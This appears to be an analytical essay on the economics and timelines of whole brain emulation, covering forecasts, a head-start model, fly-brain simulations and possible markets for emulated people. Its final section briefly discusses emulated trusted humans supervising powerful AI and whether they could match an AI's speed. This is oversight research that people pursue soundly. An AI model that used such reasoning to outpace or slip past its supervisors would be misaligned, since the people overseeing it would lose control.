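Small errors in those rules could ruin an emulation as a worker. Sleep loss and common psychiatric drugs change how people learn and feel without changing most of their brain's wiring. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might behave like the original person after months on an unsuitable drug. It could do well in a job interview and become unreliable a few weeks later.

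### When might a human emulation arrive?

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human figure is less than he estimates a human connectome alone would cost today, so he must be counting on costs to keep falling. He warns that costs could be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years.

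*State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives a vaguer estimate, placing a human project "in about a decade or more" and comparing it to the Human Genome Project. The field would then be very different from today's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people now work directly on emulation. New projects also have to gather data first. Stanford scientists plan to spend five years collecting it for a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the model is feasible or would be useful.

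Schons forecasts a generic human brain assembled from many people's data, not a copy of any one person. This seriously limits its usefulness to employers. A lawyer's training is stored in the connections of that lawyer's brain, and combining many brains would probably blur it. A generic emulation might have to learn a profession from the beginning, which would require plasticity rules that nobody has worked out yet.

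The neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues were much less optimistic. Their median dates were 2045 for emulating a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Only 7 to 12 per cent of the people invited took part, and respondents couldn't choose a date between 2095 and 2125, so the human date is approximate. The survey also set a high standard by requiring that nobody could tell the emulation's behaviour from the original's.

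Sandberg used a probabilistic model instead. An emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is ready:

*T* = max(*T*_hardware, *T*_scanning, *T*_neuroscience)

In each of 100,000 runs, the program draws each date at random from a range that Sandberg considered plausible. It also draws the level of detail an emulation needs and a computer budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Among the runs in which emulation arrives, the median date is 2064, and half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080. In a fifth of all runs, computers never become good enough.

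Hanson objected to an earlier version, with a median of 2059, because it assumed that the cost of computing would soon stop falling for good and that project budgets would never grow. In just over half of its runs, computers never became good enough for emulation. Hanson found this wildly implausible, since it would mean that growing a brain in a womb would always be cheaper than manufacturing one.

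Sandberg's later version includes a test without the floor. The median arrival date moved later, to 2115, because the new curve followed the long-run trend in computing costs and missed the faster progress after 2000. Hanson's objection is a good reason to reject the runs in which emulation never arrives, but the date depends heavily on the choice of curve. Sandberg describes the inputs as guesses and says readers should take the results "with a great deal of salt".

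The model is more useful for showing why it matters which obstacle is overcome last. In 56 per cent of the successful runs hardware comes last, so the first emulation takes up a project's whole computer budget. A $1 billion machine that lasts three years costs about $38,000 an hour, which is close to today's estimated price and more than any ordinary employer would pay. In 35 per cent of the runs neuroscience comes last. Chips have often become very cheap by then, so thousands of emulations could start work soon after the first.

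The cost essay estimates when emulation will arrive relative to human-level AI. It expects human-level AI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and emulation later. Even if AI planned the experiments and corrected the traces, neurons would still take one to three months to mature in a dish, and chemical treatment of the brain would take weeks. Builders would also have to test the whole process on mice. The essay says the work could take six months if everything succeeds the first time and about $10 billion is available for equipment, but considers more than a year more likely.

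| Forecast | Human emulation | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Schons's essay, 2026 | late 2040s | 20 to 50 years later |
| Survey of neuroscientists, 2024 | 2125 | 2075 to 2200 |
| Sandberg's model, 2014 | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 |
| The same model without a cost floor | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 |
| Cost essay, 2026 | a year or more after human-level AI | at least six months after |

The survey's range runs from the year by which respondents saw a 10 per cent chance to the year by which they saw a 90 per cent chance, while the model's ranges cover the middle half of its results. Even if Schons's date is right, emulations would come first only if AI had not reached human level by the late 2040s.

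### How long would a head start last?

Suppose that when emulations arrive, AI research at its ordinary pace still needs *Y* years to reach human level. Hanson measures this distance in doublings of the world economy, because he expects emulations to speed up AI research about as much as they speed up innovation in general. The economy now doubles roughly every 15 years. If emulations made it double every *d* months, then

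head start in months = (*Y* / 15) × *d*

Hanson's range for reaching human-level AI is two to four centuries. He took the midpoint, 300 years, and supposed that emulations arrive halfway through. That leaves 150 years of research, or ten doublings of the economy. If the economy then doubles monthly, emulations arrive ten months before human-level AI. Those months would seem far longer to emulations running at a thousand times human speed, but not to ones running at five times, the cost essay's upper estimate for today's chips.

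| AI research left at the ordinary pace | Doublings | Head start | Felt at 1,000 times human speed | Felt at 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 years | 10 | 10 months | 830 years | 4 years |
| 20 years | 1.3 | 40 days | 110 years | 7 months |
| 5 years | 0.3 | 10 days | 28 years | 7 weeks |

Hanson thought emulations might speed up AI research by less than a factor of two relative to other innovation, which would still leave at least five doublings. He considered the objection that a million brilliant emulated researchers, each running a million times faster than a person, could finish the remaining research almost at once. He replied that they would cost as much as a trillion ordinary emulations, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them. He also cited evidence that progress rises with roughly the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred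 times as many researchers would produce only ten times as much progress. If half of the economy's growth came from making more emulations instead of from new ideas, ten doublings would become twenty.

These replies are reasonable, but the head start they support depends on the assumption that 150 years of AI research remain at the start. Given the progress of the past few years, the lower rows of the table are more realistic.

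Monthly doubling also requires vast numbers of cheap emulations. If emulations stayed expensive, they would hardly affect the economy, and a five-year lead over AI would last about five years. Few emulations would find work in that time, because most employers could hire a person for less.

### Would brain research speed up AI first?

Research on emulation could also shorten emulation's lead over AI by helping AI developers. Some people who worry about AI argue that nobody can build a complete emulation without first making many partial ones. An emulated person needs working memory, motives, a sense of balance and much else, while an AI developer might need to know only how the cortex learns. Laboratories would probably discover this long before they could emulate a person, and AI companies could use the discovery immediately. Filling gaps in the data with machine learning would make this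 outcome more likely, because it is easier to train a system to be capable than to make it capable in exactly the way one person is.

The cost essay estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation would bring human-level AI forward by less than a day, or about four days on its highest assumptions. It lists 20 major advances in deep learning and finds that neuroscience strongly influenced only two, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used for images. It finds a weak connection for five more and none for the other 13. From this record and from research spending, it attributes about 3 per cent of current AI progress to neuroscience. The extra $100 million would be about 7 per cent of a year's relevant neuroscience spending, and multiplying the two percentages gives 0.2 per cent of a year.

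That is a convincing answer for a $100 million grant, but a human emulation might cost tens of billions. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, $50 billion would bring AI forward by about 13 months. The effect could be much smaller, because additional spending usually achieves less, or much larger if the brain's learning method is what AI was missing. Most of the money would also have to arrive before human-level AI to make any difference, and the field currently receives very little.

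### What if AI development stopped?

A halt to AI development could give researchers time to build emulations, but on Schons's forecast it would have to last at least until the late 2040s. A halt with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have about a one in three chance of lasting that long, and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting until 2125, the neuroscientists' median date.

The halt would also have to exempt emulation. Governments might enforce the halt by restricting advanced chips, but one emulation needs tens of thousands of them, and emulations can become affordable only if hardware keeps getting cheaper. Regulators would need to permit research on how the brain learns while preventing AI companies from using the results. Unless governments also withdrew existing AI, emulations could find work only in jobs that AI had not mastered before the halt.

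The cost essay considers a scenario in which governments stop anyone from making AI more powerful once it reaches roughly human level. AI could then help to build emulations during the halt, perhaps in 12 months. The essay estimates about a 1 per cent chance that the world would sustain such a halt and that emulations would be useful during it. If the halt could collapse at any time and lasted 12 months on average, it would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting long enough. Spending $100 million on emulation in advance would save only about nine days and improve the odds of finishing in time by less than one percentage point. The emulations would be trusted people helping to manage dangerous AI. They would have no head start in ordinary jobs, because human-level AI could already do them.

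## What have brain simulations been used for so far?

Nobody can buy a human emulation yet, so the best available evidence about demand is why people have funded or built brain models so far. Over about the past 20 years, governments, charities, companies and hobbyists have put money or time into models of worms, flies, rodents and parts of the human brain.

### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to emulate because it has only about 300 neurons. In 2011, a group made up mostly of volunteers founded OpenWorm, an open-source project to simulate the whole animal. A crowdfunding campaign in 2014 raised about $120,000 for a digital worm that people could run in a web browser. The project produced a simulated body that wriggles through fluid, several models of the nervous system, and software that other worm researchers use.

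In 2014 Timothy Busbice, one of the founders, also used a simplified version of the connectome to drive a Lego robot, with a sonar sensor in place of the worm's nose and wheels in place of its muscles. The robot rolled forward and backed away from obstacles, which toy robots have done for decades with a few lines of ordinary code. In 2024, a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence used 136 detailed model neurons to steer a soft simulated body towards food.

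Critics of emulation still cite the worm C. elegans, because 40 years after its connectome appeared, no digital worm behaves convincingly like a real one. This is a fair point about how hard emulation is, but it is little evidence about demand. Nobody has made money from a simulated worm's behaviour, which has no commercial value even in a real worm. The volunteers who worked on the simulation and their backers wanted to find out whether it could work, and the biologists wanted a tool.

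### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The largest sums went to Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. He started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 with an IBM supercomputer and mostly Swiss government money. Its best-known result, published in 2015, was a detailed model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with 31,000 neurons and some 37 million synapses. The project closed at the end of 2024.

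Markram had promised far more. He told a TED audience in 2009 that if Blue Brain succeeded, he would send a hologram of a whole-brain emulation to speak to them in ten years, according to *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026).

In 2013 the European Union made a related plan, the Human Brain Project, one of its flagship research programmes. The project was meant to simulate rodent and human brains at several scales, with benefits for medicine and computing, at a cost of about €1 billion over ten years. It ended up costing roughly €600 million, of which the EU paid about two-thirds. Neuroscientists soon criticised how the project was run in open letters. Markram lost the leadership in 2015, and the project turned partly to building databases, brain atlases and computing services for other researchers.

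Mineault partly blames the governance of a project with more than 100 institutions, but he blames the idea more. The project set out to simulate cellular details when researchers had not measured most of them, and it never planned to measure them. He quotes the reviewers of one recent paper from the collaboration, who found its results solid but thought a much smaller part of the model could probably have produced them. The Allen Institute in Seattle spent the same decade cataloguing cell types and recording from neurons, and it released the data sets it had promised for free.

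Companies did come out of this work. In 2018 Markram founded inait, a Lausanne company that offers AI based on Blue Brain's research, and in 2025 it announced a partnership with Microsoft to develop products for finance and robotics. SpiNNcloud Systems, in Dresden, sells computers built from a neuromorphic chip that the Human Brain Project helped fund. One customer, Leipzig University, wanted a machine to screen molecules for new drugs. These firms sell brain-derived AI and the hardware to run it. Neither offers a simulated brain as a worker, although few people were better placed to try.

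### Eon's fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate brains, announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. Its video shows a simulated fly moving around a virtual world, controlled by a model of its brain. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the fly more modestly as a work in progress and a first step. Eon built the fly mostly from existing parts: the connectome of an adult female fly, which other scientists had published in 2024, a model of the fly's brain, a model of its body called NeuroMechFly, and a standard physics simulator.

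Reports on the fly often included a high accuracy figure. According to Robohorizon's *EON Uploaded a Fruit Fly's Brain, and It Actually Works* (2026), Eon's founder, Michael Andregg, said the fly reached 91 per cent "behavioral accuracy". The announcement, as carried by Human Progress, instead gives 95 per cent for an earlier model of the brain alone. That model is almost certainly the one Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, and the 91 per cent figure probably comes from the same work.

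Shiu's team switched neurons on and off in their model, predicted which of them would make a fly feed or clean itself, and checked predictions in living flies. A percentage from such a test is the share of correct predictions about selected neurons in a few circuits. It cannot measure the accuracy of the fly in the video, because the 2024 model had no body and so no behaviour to compare. The two published figures also differ, so neither is a reliable measure of how faithful Eon's fly is.

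*You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes how a programmer with no training in neuroscience spent three days rebuilding part of the demonstration on a laptop to find out what the brain model contributed. Eon had not released the code for the demonstration, so the programmer used an early version of the brain code. The fly hopped and shuffled forwards because the program was directly stimulating a type of neuron called P9, though for a while the programmer believed that the fly was choosing to approach some sugar. In a real fly, P9 sends a command to walk forward to the nerve cord, which controls the legs. This model had no nerve cord, so the program passed the command to the body software, which produced the walking movements. An attempt to trigger grooming from the antennae made the front legs flail. Simulating five seconds of activity took at least ten minutes.

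Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made the point more rigorously. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, The Transmitter reported, her team posted a preprint about a "digital sphinx" with the body of a fly and the brain of a worm. The program sent signals about the fly's joints to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random. A neural network then turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs, and the team trained that network until the legs moved as they do in recordings of real flies. The sphinx learned to walk, but worms have no legs, so this ability must have come from the trained network rather than the worm's wiring.

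This means that a video of lifelike walking is no evidence that a connectome is producing the walk, though it does not prove that Eon's fly worked in the same way. Eon's investors, like OpenWorm's backers, are paying for what the technology might become, because a virtual fly has no obvious customers.

### What people did with a free fly

The most popular brain model so far was released for free in 2026. Janelia, a research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, had worked for a decade with Google Research and other partners to map the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. According to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026), Janelia put the finished data online on 8 June, and the main file is only 1.1 gigabytes. The public took notice when the paper appeared on 3 September.

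The next day Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, posted a video in which a simulation of all 166,700 neurons controlled a fly in the game Minecraft. Ferreira (2026), in *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet*, reports that the video had millions of views within a day. On 6 September a software engineer, Alex Wormuth, announced that he was training the fly to play the shooting game Doom. On 7 September Jessica Paquette posted a version for Super Mario 64, which Gizmodo (2026) describes as making Mario jump and walk repeatedly into walls. Within another week, simulated flies had played the rhythm game Beat Saber, parked a car, carved a kebab, written LinkedIn posts and struck the poses of "Y.M.C.A." in response to four musical tones.

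Wormuth's second project, Stonkfly, is the closest anyone has come to giving a simulated brain a paid job. Tom's Hardware's *Engineer turns simulated fly brain into a crypto day trader* explains how it works. The program shows the fly a cryptocurrency's price chart as a 320-by-180-pixel picture spread across its two eyes. Every half second, the simulation outputs a decision to buy, sell or hold. If the portfolio gains value, the program stimulates 15 cells that signal reward, and if it loses value, two cells that signal something unpleasant. The fly can place up to 24 orders a day of up to $10 each, so even a 1 per cent profit on every order after fees would earn at most $2.40 a day. *Fly Brain Connectome Used To Trade Stocks And Play Games* (Posch, 2026) reports that Wormuth had not yet checked whether Stonkfly makes a profit.

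Other people looked for their profit in the fly's fame, by launching joke cryptocurrencies named after the craze.

### Is the fly playing?

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault reviewed those projects whose code he could find and concluded that most do not show a complete loop in which the fly's senses drive its brain and its brain drives its movement. The first reason he gives is that a connectome leaves out some information about the brain.

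A connectome can be written as a table *A*, in which the entry *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, with a minus sign if *j* inhibits its targets. The table does not give the strength of a synapse, its delay, or the electrical properties of the cells. The simplest simulations, including Shiu's, fill these gaps by assuming that all neurons are alike and that every synapse is equally strong:

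*w*ᵢⱼ = *c* × *A*ᵢⱼ

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the effect of a spike in neuron *j* on the voltage of neuron *i*, and *c* is a single number for the whole brain, which the modellers find by trial and error. In Shiu's model, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activates the neurons for feeding, which is surprising given how simple the model is.

A fly has no neurons for firing a shotgun in Doom, however, so the programmer has to decide which cells receive the picture and which cells' activity counts as pressing a button. Then something has to learn the game. In some projects it is an extra network *D*, which reads the activity *r* of the simulated neurons and picks the action:

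action = *D*(*r*)

If *D* is flexible enough and gets enough training, it can learn to play from almost any *r* that still carries some information about the screen. The fly's brain then only passes information from the screen to *D*, which a simpler connection could do more efficiently. Other projects train the connectome's own connections until the whole system performs the task, which keeps the fly's wiring but replaces its original function. Mineault says "it's cool but the connectome is beside the point".

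The Beat Saber fly's maker admitted that it had trained on one song, could not play others, and makes little use of what it sees. The song is the same each time, so a network that has learned when to swing doesn't need to see the blocks.

*A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) tests whether the fly's wiring improves performance on two tasks, addition and language, by comparing it with scrambled versions. Each scrambled version starts as a copy of the real connectome, which has 25.6 million connections. A program repeatedly picks two connections, say from *a* to *b* and from *c* to *d*, and swaps their ends, so that *a* connects to *d* and *c* to *b*. Every neuron keeps the same number of inputs and outputs, but the larger patterns disappear. According to Popular AI, the real wiring did better than the scrambled versions on both tasks after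 the same training. Popular AI also mentions another study that found no consistent advantage for real wiring in a search task.

So the fly's wiring may be useful for tasks other than controlling a fly, as the search method based on its sense of smell already suggested. But a buyer would want to know how it compares with an ordinary network that engineers designed for the task, and outperforming a scrambled version of the wiring doesn't show that.

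Even so, Mineault likes to see the public playing with a real scientific result, and he thinks some of the more careful projects may lead to real science. The release of the nerve cord data matters most here, because it lets modellers connect the brain to a simulated body through the fly's own wiring instead of a network trained for the purpose. Getting that to work in an intact connectome is still a research problem.

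During the craze, purpose-built AI did programming work that the simulated flies could not do. Smith built his Minecraft fly, which walked into walls, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Paquette wrote that the same AI had produced all the code for hers.

### Models for laboratories and hospitals

Scientists have found more serious uses for brain models, although the most successful models are hardly emulations. In April 2025 a team led by Andreas Tolias of Stanford published a "digital twin" of the part of a mouse's brain that processes vision. They trained a neural network on about 15 hours of recordings from mice watching film clips, and it predicts how thousands of real neurons will respond to a new image. It also predicts some of a neuron's anatomy. Tolias told Stanford Medicine (2025) that an accurate model allows many more experiments, and that researchers can then test the most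 promising ones in the real brain. For example, a laboratory looking for the picture that most excites a particular neuron could try 100,000 pictures on the model overnight and show the mouse only the best ten.

The model contains no simulated cells, so it is closer to a distilled copy than to an emulation. Even in neuroscience, emulations have to compete with purpose-built AI, which needs far less data about the tissue. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, provided much of the money for the wider programme, about $100 million. It hoped that studying the cortex would lead to better machine learning, and was not seeking emulations.

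Hospitals have a stronger reason to model a particular person's brain. Surgeons can sometimes cure severe epilepsy by removing the tissue where the seizures begin, but they first have to find it, and its location differs between patients. A group in Marseille led by Viktor Jirsa, with support from the Human Brain Project, builds a model of each patient's brain from scans and recordings and simulates seizures in it. French hospitals have used this method in a trial with over 300 patients. The customer here wants a copy of one individual's brain, or at least of the features that matter for the operation, but the copy is very coarse. Each point in the model represents the average activity of a large population of neurons. Such a model is near the bottom of Sandberg and Bostrom's list and can run on ordinary computers.

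Stanford's Digital Brain Project, which the university launched on 2 November 2026, is the most ambitious plan of this kind for people. The team intends to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 volunteers, or 140 hours each, and train a single large neural network on them. It will use both a slow scanner that tracks blood flow to within about a millimetre and a helmet that detects the brain's magnetic fields to the millisecond but locates them poorly. In the first of ten rounds of experiments, volunteers will watch and listen to scenes, answer questions from memory and describe what they experienced. The main donors are the venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary, and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai is also contributing. Stanford would not tell The Transmitter how much they are giving.

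In *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, Chan (2026) reports that Daniel Yamins, one of the project's researchers, described the aim as helping doctors find where to intervene in a diseased brain to make it healthy. That could mean choosing a target for an implant or for magnetic stimulation. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes clinical uses as a longer-term hope and the near-term product as a model that other scientists can test and improve. The team will give researchers its data and models for free. When the student newspaper reported on the launch, the team was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit its first volunteers.

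The scans may be too coarse for this plan to work. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, and the scanners measure only their combined effect. If one neuron fires ten times and its neighbour is silent, the total is the same as if each had fired five times. The Stanford team hypothesises that a model made to match both kinds of scan and the volunteers' behaviour will infer the finer detail and rival recordings from inside the skull. It might, if only one pattern of fine activity fits all the data, but nobody has shown this.

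Neuroscientists also disagree about what such models are good for. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in the approach, and that Meta and Neuralink are among those that released or began building such models during the year. In *The Journal of Neuroscience*, Brunton and Mineault debated whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps to explain it, and whether explaining it also requires a model of the body. Doctors could use reliable predictions without an explanation, but treatment changes the brain, and a network trained only on data from healthy people watching films may predict badly after a drug or an electrode has changed how the brain responds.

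Drug testing shows the difficulty best. A new drug acts on particular molecules in particular cells, and the Stanford model will include neither. It could learn a drug's effects from scans of people who had taken it, but that requires testing the drug on people first. Predicting the effects in advance would require a model with the right receptors in the right places, so it would need one of the more detailed and expensive levels of emulation. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) defines a digital twin as a re-creation of a single brain that can still learn and adapt as the original did. Drug companies might well pay for such a twin, but nobody is close to offering one.

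### Who the customers have been

Governments and philanthropists provided nearly all the money in these cases, and other researchers got most of the results for free. A public map of the fly's brain may save hundreds of laboratories years of effort without earning Janelia anything. But this lack of revenue limits how much development research demand could fund. The Human Brain Project spent about €600 million over ten years and met fierce resistance from neuroscientists, many of whom thought their field had better uses for the money. If a human emulation costs even $10 billion, the very low end of Schons's "tens of billions", it would need about 15 times as much funding.

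The customers also tended to want only part of what an emulation provides. IARPA wanted the brain's algorithms, epilepsy surgeons want to know where seizures start, and vision researchers want to predict what a neuron will do next. In each case, a cheaper model that leaves out almost everything else about the brain has served them better so far. This could change as the science advances, because laboratories that study memory or psychiatric illness may need to model far more of the brain.

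The fly simulations are a much weaker guide to whether human emulations would be valuable. Their popularity shows what people will do with a simulated brain that fits in a 1.1-gigabyte file and costs nothing to run. A human emulation would need millions of times as much memory, and few people would pay $40,000 an hour to run one for projects like playing Doom. The fly simulations have also earned nothing, but that isn't evidence against the value of emulated workers, because even a perfect emulation of a fly could only do what flies do.

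Mineault notes that wiring is very similar from one fly brain to the next and determines much of the brain's function, while more of the function of the mammalian cortex depends on learning. The fly models therefore have little learned skill to preserve, and most of them leave out plasticity altogether, so they have not tested whether emulation can preserve the learned skills that an emulated worker would sell. Nobody would pay to emulate a fly so that it could outlive its body either, though people might pay for this for themselves or their relatives.

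Emulating an animal would provide evidence about the labour market only if the animal had a trained skill that people already pay for, as a sheepdog does. If farmers bought robots controlled by an emulation of a champion dog when they could have bought robots with ordinary software, that would be real evidence for Hanson's side. Schons forecasts that a convincing emulation of a mouse is still some years away.

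## Would emulations be mainly a hobby?

If purpose-built AI does every paid job for less than an emulation costs to run, no employer will run one. Any remaining emulations would belong to people who want them for their own sake, much as enthusiasts now run old games on emulators. This claim follows from the efficiency argument, and some critics of emulation have come close to making it. Tyler, in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, expects other kinds of machine intelligence to arrive first and leave few people interested in copying brains, just as few are interested in aeroplanes with flapping wings. A commenter at Overcoming Bias expects precisely simulated brains to arrive late and have "low economic significance".

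To state the claim exactly, let *a* be what AI charges for a piece of work, and *u* the extra that a buyer would pay because a particular person's emulation did it. Running the emulation is worthwhile if

*a* + *u* ≥ *h*

With *a* at a few dollars or less and *h* at $40,000 an hour, *u* has to cover almost the whole cost. The hobby claim is that only private enthusiasts will ever have a *u* that large. That claim would be wrong if some organisations also needed a particular person, or if private buyers had reasons too serious to call a hobby.

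### A pastime with paying customers

Retro gaming is a real industry, though a small one. Rosenthal, who worked on digital preservation at Stanford's libraries, put it at $200 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of the video games industry, in *Talk on Emulation at CNI* (2015), even though free copies of old games were easy to find. He mentioned Digital Eclipse, a company that hoped to sell high-quality reissues. Digital Eclipse now belongs to Atari and released a collection of early *Mortal Kombat* games in October 2025, according to Atari (2026).

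WN Hub's *Atari reported the highest annual revenue in the last 10 years* (2026) puts Atari's revenue for the year to March 2026 at €56 million, its best in a decade, with €46.1 million coming from games. Much of this has little to do with emulation. Atari also sells remakes and new games, and Quartr's *Atari (ATA) H2 25/26 earnings summary* (2026) attributes €11.8 million to a newly acquired publisher. But in April 2026 Atari valued emulation enough to buy Implicit Conversions, a firm that specialises in it (WN Hub, 2026).

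Running old software as a hobby is affordable because it needs little computing. Rosenthal quotes a calculation that a 15-minute session in the cloud cost about €0.02. Running an emulated person for 15 minutes would cost $10,000, around half a million times as much. Fans also do much of the work for free. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, had nearly 36,000 items in its software collection by 2015 and relied on visitors to report most of the faults. Scholarly software has no such fans, so its preservation depends on grants.

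Businesses pay for emulation when they still depend on old software and replacing it would cost more. Rosenthal's *Emulation & Virtualization as Preservation Strategies* describes how Apple used an emulator to keep customers' programs running when it moved the Macintosh to new processors in the 1990s. Stromasys sells emulators of discontinued computers to firms whose factories still run on programs written for those machines.

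An employer might want an emulated person for the same reason, if the only engineer who understood a vital system had died. But the need would probably be temporary. Apple dropped the old Macintosh programs once most customers had moved on, and a company with an emulated engineer would have AI question her and write down the answers. After 500 hours of questioning, at a cost of $20 million plus the scan, the company might not need her again.

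### Surviving as an emulation

The person whose brain is copied has the most reason to pay for an emulation, because an AI imitation would be useful only to the people they leave behind.

Whether an emulation would provide survival is partly a philosophical question. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation* (2022) suggests that it might, if reproducing the connectome reproduces how the brain functions and if a person's identity consists of their personality, memories, emotions and so on. A sceptic can accept the first condition and reject the second. If a scan left the original brain unharmed, two people would have the same memories, and the original would still die. Destroying the brain during the scan would avoid having two people, but it is hard to see how it could turn a copy into a continuation of the original. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, also examines the philosophical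 assumptions behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. The size of the market, though, depends on whether customers believe that an emulation would let them survive.

*The Cyborg Myth* (2026) objects that nobody in their right mind would want to live for ever once they had thought it through, citing the philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams argued that an endless life would eventually become unbearable, because a person would either run out of reasons to continue or change so much that they could not now want that later life. This might limit how long customers want to be emulated, but someone dying at 50 may want only another 30 years.

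The best evidence of demand is what people already pay for a small chance of survival. Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, charges about $80,000 to preserve a customer's head at very low temperature and about $220,000 for the whole body. Someone who pays $80,000 for what they think is a 5 per cent chance of revival must value revival at $1.6 million or more. But such people are rare. Cryonics organisations have preserved several hundred people since 1967, and a few thousand more have signed up. In 2018 Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains for future uploading, had about 25 people on a waiting list that required a refundable $10,000 deposit.

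Some people who argue about emulation expect to be customers themselves. A reader at Overcoming Bias proposed a bet with Hanson that emulations' salaries would always stay below 10 per cent of GDP, and the discussion turned to whether a loser in cryonic suspension would have to pay when revived.

Demand for a working emulation would probably be higher than demand for cryonics, since most people doubt that anyone will ever revive cryonics customers. A public demonstration in which an emulated person talked to relatives who recognised them would change many minds. The number of buyers would then depend mainly on the price.

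### The company of someone in particular

A widow might pay to talk to an emulation of her dead husband. Unlike him, she may be satisfied with an imitation, and these are already on sale. In 2023 the Chinese company Super Brain charged $1,400 to $2,800 for a basic talking likeness of a dead relative, and the same money would buy two to four minutes of an emulation.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares AI to glass crystals, which sparkle like diamonds, and emulations to diamonds grown in a laboratory. The comparison suits this market because people who buy engagement rings often care what the stone is as well as how it looks. A widow might likewise feel that an AI imitation of her husband was only telling her what he would have said.

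Pet cloning provides some evidence that people will pay for a physical link to an individual. ViaGen, a company in Texas, charges about $50,000 to clone a dog, which produces a puppy with the old dog's genes but none of its memories. An emulation of a dead spouse, for example, would be a much closer copy because it would remember the marriage. Still, $50,000 buys only an hour and a quarter of emulated time, and most people who lose a dog get an ordinary puppy.

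Fans seem to accept a less complete re-creation of a person than widows do. The London show *ABBA Voyage* uses digital likenesses of the band as they looked in the 1970s, with no brain simulation, and more than a million people saw it within about a year of its opening in 2022.

### A known person's judgement

In 2022 a bidder at a charity auction paid $19 million for lunch with the investor Warren Buffett. If the lunch lasted three hours, that is over $6 million an hour, about 160 times the price of an emulated hour. But some of the money was a gift to charity, and some was for having a good story to tell. The rest depended on there being only one Buffett, because if a thousand copies advised rival investors, none of those investors would gain much of an advantage.

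While an expert is alive and available, hiring them is cheaper than running an emulation. Once the expert dies or is unavailable, the alternative to an emulation is an AI trained to predict what they would have said. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model use the transcripts to answer questions as each person would. On a standard social survey, the model predicted people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

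Reproducing survey answers is much easier than reproducing exceptional judgement, and an interview misses whatever the person can't put into words. An emulation might therefore do better than an imitation in unfamiliar situations. But a firm could cheaply test an imitation against an executive's past decisions to see how often it went wrong.

Occasional consultation is a more plausible use. A foundation with billions of dollars might want to ask its late founder whether a new project was what she had intended, and an hour-long consultation at $40,000 would cost about as much as a legal opinion. Storing her emulation between consultations would cost more. At $20 per terabyte a month, the 3 to 5 petabytes that describe one brain would cost about $720,000 to $1.2 million a year to store.

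### Jobs that only a human may hold

Law and custom reserve some roles for humans, however capable machines become. Courts in the United States and Britain have ruled that only a person can be named as the inventor on a patent, and in practice jurors, elected politicians and priests must also be people. A copy of a human seems to have a better claim to such roles than other software does. But an emulation that cost $40,000 an hour to run would have to compete with more than eight billion people, nearly all of whom would work for less.

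The law would also have to treat an emulation as human. Tyler expects people to deny machines equal rights and the vote, at least at first. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, accept that some digital minds could have moral or political status but warn that current human norms may not always suit beings so different from us. For example, if emulations could vote, a party with enough hardware could copy a loyal supporter a million times before polling day.

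Legal recognition would make emulations more expensive to employ. A reader commenting at Econlib asked how anyone could deny an emulation the minimum wage once it demanded to be treated like other people. If the law also forbade switching it off between shifts, an employer would have to pay for the hardware even while the emulation rested.

The exceptions are positions that belong to one individual, such as the leader of a religious movement or a founder with a controlling share of a company. The religious leader's followers might accept an emulation as the same leader and raise whatever money it cost to run. Inheritance law would be an obstacle for the founder, though, because a destructive scan would usually count as death and the shares would pass to the heirs.

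### Trusted people to watch over AI

Governments or AI companies might want to copy people they trust and have the copies supervise powerful AI. This would be paid work that depended on the worker being human, so it is a serious exception to the claim that emulations would be mainly a hobby.

Tomasik argues for emulated supervisors on the basis of speed. An AI on fast chips could think much faster than a biological supervisor, but an emulated supervisor would also run on chips, so the AI would lose any advantage that came simply from being digital. Nick Bostrom gave this argument little weight because emulations might still be far less intelligent than the AI. Tomasik replied that AI's main short-run advantage would be speed, and that greater intelligence would take time and effort to develop. Even so, he expects other AI to dominate in the long run, since human brains "are only so smart"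 at any speed.

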